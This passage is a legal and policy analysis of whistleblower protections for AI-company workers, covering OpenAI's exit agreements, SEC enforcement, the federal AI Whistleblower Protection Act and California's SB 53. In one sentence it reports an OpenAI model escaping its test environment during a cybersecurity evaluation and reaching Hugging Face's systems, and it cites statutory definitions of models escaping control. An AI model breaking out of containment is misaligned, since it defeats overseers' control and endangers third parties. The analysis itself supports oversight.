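OpenAI backed down within a day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized and said that the company would not take back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known the agreements allowed it. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on those provisions. OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from their non-disparagement obligations, unless the obligations were mutual, and dropped the clause from its standard exit papers. As Bullock and Arnold observe, the law that had let OpenAI propose these terms did not change, so any other lab could still propose similar ones.

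The retreat also left open whether the earlier contracts had broken Rule 21F-17. One or more anonymous whistleblowers, represented by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, filed a complaint with the SEC. In a letter sent on their behalf on July 1, 2024, they asked the agency's chairman, Gary Gensler, to investigate. Zuckerman Law did not represent them and appears to have made no public comment on the case.

The letter made four main allegations about OpenAI's agreements:

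- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential.
- Employees had to waive whistleblower awards.

Nicodemus reports in *Employees accuse OpenAI of illegal NDAs blocking whistleblower rights* that the whistleblowers also alleged staff had to notify OpenAI of contacts with regulators. If the allegations are accurate, the SEC had a strong case. It had already penalized KBR for requiring consent and several other companies for making people waive awards. The changes OpenAI had made would not have been a defense, since KBR paid a penalty even though it agreed to correct its wording.

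ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that neither OpenAI nor the SEC immediately responded when the Associated Press asked about the letter. Five senators wrote to Altman that July, and Senator Chuck Grassley sent his own questions in August. In October OpenAI published what it said was its longstanding policy on raising concerns. The policy forbids retaliation and recognizes employees' right to report to agencies such as the SEC. AIWI warns that the promise of no retaliation may not be legally binding.

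The SEC has announced no action against OpenAI. It does not normally discuss open cases, so it may still be investigating, or it may have investigated and dropped the matter. Even a successful case might have cost OpenAI very little. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed the agreements. At Foot Locker's rate of $1,000 per agreement, the penalty for 500 would be $500,000, less than a third of what Kokotajlo alone stood to lose.

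Publicity seems to have changed more contracts than the SEC did. Anthropic said in July 2024 that it was removing non-disparagement terms from its severance agreements and would not enforce the old ones. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave only Anthropic full marks for stating explicitly that such agreements cannot block safety reports. OpenAI and Google each scored seven out of ten, and Meta and xAI scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection.

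### Penalties without a victim

Employers' lawyers object that the SEC punishes companies for wording that harmed nobody. Pillsbury remarks that the SEC charged Foot Locker without any apparent fraud or loss to investors, even though the company had cooperated. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce made a broader criticism after a 2022 case in which the SEC penalized David Hansen, a technology executive, for cutting off computer access for an employee who had raised concerns. Holland & Knight's *Overblown?* says Peirce objected that the employee had tipped off the SEC a month earlier and that nothing showed Hansen knew. Peirce also warned the SEC against using settlements to impose requirements that Congress never authorized.

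A clause that succeeds in silencing employees leaves no evidence, because people who decide not to report do not usually tell the SEC. If the agency had to find them before acting, it could act only against clauses that had failed. OpenAI's agreements illustrate the difficulty, because signers could not even reveal that the agreements existed. *Recent SEC Enforcement Put Pressure on Companies to Not Stifle Whistleblowing*, from Whistleblower Network News, quotes Stephen Kohn's comment to the Wall Street Journal that NDAs can have "a chilling effect on an entire workforce". The SEC brought more cases because it found that those from 2016 and 2017 had not persuaded enough companies to fix their contracts.

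That answer is convincing for written clauses, which every departing employee reads, but it does not address Peirce's point about Hansen, whose alleged interference came after the report. The current SEC seems to accept that answer for clauses. In April 2026 the SEC (2026) criticized its previous leadership for bringing record-keeping and crypto cases that it said involved no direct harm to investors, yet it fined Foot Locker six weeks later.

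### One clause and three recipients

Suppose the safety tester in San Francisco has signed an agreement with this clause: "The employee will not disclose confidential information about the company's models to any third party without the company's written consent." The tester has evidence that the lab misled investors about its biological-weapons tests and is thinking of sending it to the SEC, the California attorney general or a journalist.

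| Recipient | Does Rule 21F-17 apply? | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Yes | Dodd-Frank's claim against retaliation, and trade secret immunity |
| California attorney general | No | Section 1102.5 and trade secret immunity, if the tester suspects a violation of law |
| Journalist | No | None from these laws |

Like KBR's statement, the clause requires the company's consent and makes no exception for the SEC. The SEC could penalize the lab for the wording alone, and a court following the reasoning in *Collector's Coffee* should refuse to enforce the clause against the tester's report.

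The rule covers only communication with SEC staff, so it doesn't protect a report to the attorney general. Some other agencies also limit such contracts. A&O Shearman's *SEC Reaches Three Separate Resolutions In Continued Focus On Whistleblowers* (2024) notes that the federal commodities regulator has a similar rule and brought its first case under it in 2024. Zuckerman Law's *SEC Issues Landmark Order Barring Gag Clauses* describes guidance from the federal agency for workplace discrimination against settlements that stop employees from filing charges. California's section 1102.5 bars employers from adopting policies against reporting violations to any government agency. A tester who gives the same evidence to a journalist has none of these protections, and the lab could sue for breach of contract.

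The lab could fix the clause for the SEC by adding that employees may report possible violations to any government agency without telling the company, and may keep any award. This would also help with the attorney general, but it would not cover talking to the journalist or reporting a danger that breaks no law.

An AI company can sue a former employee for revealing trade secrets as well as for breaking a contract, and its test results and training methods may well be trade secrets. But the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)) protects a person from liability under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The tester could therefore show the evidence to the attorney general as well as to the SEC. Employees who sue over retaliation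 can also use trade secrets in court if they file the documents containing them under seal.

Employers must mention this immunity in any contract that governs how employees, contractors or consultants handle confidential information. An employer that leaves it out cannot collect punitive damages or legal fees if it later sues the worker under the act.

The word "solely" can create problems for employees who take more than they need. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurer sued an employee who had removed company files, and a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case early because he had not yet shown that he qualified for the immunity. The act also refers only to liability under trade secret law, so a company may still try to sue for breach of contract. The immunity requires a suspected violation of law, so it would not cover a tester who reports only that a lawful model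 is dangerous.

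## Laws written for AI whistleblowers

An employee who reports a lawful but dangerous model needs a statute that protects reports of danger as well as reports of violations. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do this for a wide range of workers and risks, but Congress has not passed it. California's SB 53 is already in force but covers far fewer workers and risks.

### Who and what the federal bill covers

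The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* has six sponsors, three from each party. Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who had questioned OpenAI about its exit agreements, introduced it in May 2025. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the main sponsor in the House, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*.

The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors. Almost any business that pays them for work counts as an employer, so the bill applies well beyond AI developers. It could protect a nurse who reports that a hospital's diagnostic AI keeps missing sepsis, as well as an engineer at OpenAI.

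To be protected, the worker must report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation", or something they reasonably believe to be one. A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or near the state of the art. For example, an engineer could report that office visitors can copy the lab's newest model. The same lapse involving a model several years old would probably not count.

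An AI violation can be any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It can also be a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public health, public safety or national security. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates the importance of the danger standard with an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who foresaw this could have reported it under the bill without having to identify a law it would break.

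Workers may report to a supervisor, or to a colleague who they reasonably believe can investigate or stop the problem. Outside the company, they may go to the US attorney general, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or a member or committee of Congress. The bill also protects people who testify or help in an official investigation, but not those who talk to journalists.

The words "failure to appropriately respond" could leave an engineer who reports a danger promptly without protection. When the engineer first tells a manager, the company has usually had no chance to respond. If it fired the engineer that afternoon, it could argue that it had not yet failed to respond when the engineer made the report. A court might reject that argument because it would defeat the purpose of protecting internal reports, but the engineer could not count on that.

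Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that Congress should delete the phrase. They point out that the bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so a company could offer even a cosmetic fix as a defense. The phrase can protect a lab that has done little wrong, such as one that finds a dangerous ability and delays the release until it has fixed it. But the law for federal employees, from which the bill takes its danger standard, has worked for decades without such a condition.

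### The complaint, the lawsuit and the money

As under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a worker who suffers retaliation would first file a complaint with the Labor Department, and could then sue in federal court if the department has not ruled within 180 days. The worker could ask for a jury, but could not sue before a ruling if the worker's own bad faith caused the delay.

Gitau and colleagues describe the bill's deadline for a lawsuit as six years from the retaliation or three years from learning the key facts, "whichever is later", up to ten years. The bill doesn't contain the words "whichever is later". Read literally, it bars a lawsuit once either period has run out, although the ten-year limit would then be pointless. More importantly, these limits apply only to the lawsuit. For the complaint that must come first, the bill uses the procedure from a law for airline workers, 49 U.S.C. § 42121(b),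 which allows only 90 days. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same procedure but sets its own deadline of 180 days. Unless Congress adds a similar deadline to this bill, a worker who waits four months to file the complaint could lose the claim.

The airline law's standard of proof is much more favorable to workers. They must show that their report was a contributing factor in the punishment, and the employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that whistleblowers under Sarbanes-Oxley, which uses the same standard, need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate. According to Super Lawyers, Jason Zuckerman represented the co-chairs of Congress's whistleblower caucuses in a 2021 court brief about the standard.

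A worker who wins gets their job back with the seniority they would have had, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The bill offers no whistleblower award.

It also doesn't specify whether back pay includes equity, which can make up half of an AI engineer's earnings. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put the median pay of Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. For an engineer at that median who was out of work for a year, double back pay would be about $1.1 million if a court counted equity and between $480,000 and $620,000 if it counted only cash. Federal courts might well include equity, but in *Shah v. Skillz* a California appeals court held that stock options are not wages under state law.

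No contract can waive these rights, and an employer cannot force a worker into arbitration before they seek relief. An exit agreement like OpenAI's would not defeat a claim. But the bill doesn't stop companies from writing such agreements. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 Government Accountability Office report, which confirmed that sweeping NDAs deter workers from reporting even when the NDAs are unenforceable.

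### Amendments proposed in July 2026

Gitau and colleagues wrote their proposals for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. They want Congress to pass the bill, preferably in a stronger form. To deal with NDAs, they would add a ban on impeding protected disclosures, modeled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17.

They would also protect outside evaluators. Labs often let independent organizations test a model before its release without paying them. The researchers work for the testing organization, so the bill gives them no claim against a lab that punishes them for a bad result. The amendment would cover anyone given access to a non-public AI system by an employer under a written agreement. This is one of the most useful proposals, because these researchers are looking for the dangers the bill addresses.

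Another amendment would add breaches of state AI laws to the list of AI violations. An employee who reported a breach of SB 53 could then use the federal remedies. Workers who help a colleague make a report, or who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal, would also gain protection.

The bill contains no fines. Gitau and colleagues suggest fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the offender used or threatened force or if the whistleblower had reported a substantial and specific danger. The bill exists largely to protect reports of that kind, so the five-year maximum would apply to its most typical cases. Congress seems more likely to accept fines than prison terms for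 managers.

The amendments would make claims easier to prove by presuming retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, as California already does. The employer could rebut the presumption. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. If the law protected her objections, the presumption would require OpenAI to show that it fired her for the alleged discrimination.

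Other proposals address harms that back pay comes too late to prevent. A court could order a company to keep a worker in their job while the case continues. Foreign employees, who may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs, could get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while a complaint is pending.

The boldest proposal would protect workers who go public if earlier reports brought no adequate action, if the danger is imminent and serious, or if the normal channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or hidden evidence. Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that US law has nothing like this. The futility condition is very broad, since a worker who reasonably distrusted both the company and the government could skip them and call a reporter. Congress could leave out this condition and still protect an engineer who went public after months without an answer.

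### Support, objections and the January deadline

Twenty-two advocacy groups signed a letter backing the bill, including the National Whistleblower Center, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Government Accountability Project, according to a Grassley press release on Capitol Releases. Employers have grounds to object to the bill's breadth, because a bank that uses AI to screen loans would face the same claims as a lab that builds frontier models. They could also argue that "substantial and specific danger" is hard to apply to a technology whose risks experts dispute.

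The bill has made little progress. The Senate sent it to the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee the day it was introduced, and a bill tracker, wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), still listed that as the latest action in March 2026. In June, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but the original bill already covers them. There appears to have been no announcement that Congress adopted the amendment, and the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the bill in September.

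If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. It will compete with three bills, described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), that would create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models. Any of these three could help California employees even without a whistleblower section, because the state's section 1102.5 protects reports of federal violations and each bill would create new federal rules that a lab could break.

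### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have protected workers who told the state attorney general or labor commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on those risks. The National Law Review reported that more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in support. Newsom vetoed the bill that September for reasons unrelated to whistleblowing, chiefly its focus on the largest models.

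Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year later. It applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that as of January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have crossed the computing threshold. Others may have done so since.

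SB 53 creates new violations that every employee of these companies can report. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about such risks. All frontier developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Breaking these rules is illegal, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach.

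This helps the safety tester whose lab skipped its biological-weapons tests. If a large lab's published framework promises the tests, the tester can report the broken promise to the attorney general or a manager, even if no investor read the framework. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* argues that the federal bill should also cover breaches of a company's own safety protocols.

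Reports of danger that reveal no violation are harder to make under SB 53 because only "covered employees" may make them. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this probably includes most staff whose work relates to AI safety. But a court could limit the term to a few members of the safety team, or extend it to everyone in information security, because the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident.

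The danger must also result from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a person directs doesn't qualify under the second category.

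A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. The act doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may exclude members of Congress. The list also omits the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports.

Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and its board must receive the reports and responses every quarter. Employees can use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but to sue over retaliation they need reasonable cause for that belief. The act does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify anonymous reporters. An employee who reports in good faith but with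 thin evidence could therefore have no claim if the company identified and fired them.

SB 53 restricts contracts more than the federal bill does. Section 1107.1, which it added to the Labor Code, bars frontier developers from adopting or enforcing any policy or contract that prevents covered employees from making protected disclosures. It also bars contracts that prevent them from reporting under section 1102.5. A lab could violate these rules with an NDA it had never enforced.

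Employees who sue can recover legal fees and ask a court to block the retaliation while the case continues. They have the same advantage in proving their case as they would under the federal bill. But the fine for retaliation is still at most $10,000, while other violations of SB 53 can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

### Too few workers and too few harms

Late changes to California's SB 53 included removing contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections and cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a state Assembly committee's analysis. Opponents had objected strongly to the protections in early drafts, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, indicated in November 2025 that he could not recall key details of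 the last-minute changes.

LawAI objects that employees cannot tell whether a new kind of risk would harm 51 people or 49, and that this doubt will keep some of them from reporting. New York's law, by comparison, can cover a danger to one person. The single-incident rule also excludes a model that harms hundreds of people one at a time. Karl Koch of AIWI helped write both LawAI's analysis and the proposed federal amendments, so much of the detailed criticism comes from a small group of advocates. Their reading of the threshold is still hard to dispute, because the numbers are in the statute.

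The narrower design has some merit. Employees who manage these risks are well placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed, as the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) acknowledges. The attorney general also has no clear power to act against a danger that breaks no law, and too many lesser warnings could obscure the serious ones. The narrower bill also became law. LawAI noted that some opponents of SB 1047 approved of SB 53, and Anthropic supported it. In *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg, who represent whistleblowers at Katz Banks Kumin, call SB 53 an "imperfect law" but the strongest among the states.

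Of these reasons, only the politics justifies leaving out contractors. A contractor hired by a lab to test for biological weapons knows as much about the danger as an employee working alongside them. If the aim is well-informed reports, the law should cover people based on their work, regardless of how the company pays them.

### A contractor and a smaller danger

Suppose a contractor in San Francisco tests a lab's new health chatbot and finds that it often recommends the wrong dose of a common blood thinner. The contractor estimates that this could kill 30 people a year. A manager responds by adding a line telling users to consult a doctor. The contractor thinks this is useless and writes to the California attorney general. The lab then ends the contract.

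| | Federal bill, if passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Covers contractors | Covers only employees |
| Danger | Covers a substantial and specific danger to public health, if the lab failed to respond appropriately | Doesn't cover it: no weapon, autonomous crime or loss of control, and no single incident with more than 50 victims |
| Report to the manager | Allowed | Allowed, but only for covered employees |
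| Report to the state attorney general | Probably allowed, as a law enforcement agency | Allowed, but only for covered employees |
| Remedy for this contractor | Reinstatement, double back pay, other losses and legal costs | None |

Under the federal bill, the dispute would depend on whether the line about consulting a doctor was an appropriate response. The lab would argue that it was. The contractor would need only a reasonable belief that it was not, and evidence that users ignore such warnings would probably be enough to show that the belief was reasonable.

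The contractor has no claim under SB 53 and would still have none as an employee. Even a member of the lab's safety team would have no claim, because the danger does not meet the law's requirements for size and type. They would have to rely on section 1102.5 instead and find a law that the lab might have broken.

The same contractor would probably have a claim in New York, where the general whistleblower statute covers both contractors and dangers to public health. New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, appears to contain no retaliation section, so employees there will rely on the general statute. Illinois employees can already use the danger standard in their state's general law, and SB 315 may add protections when it takes effect at the same time as the RAISE Act.
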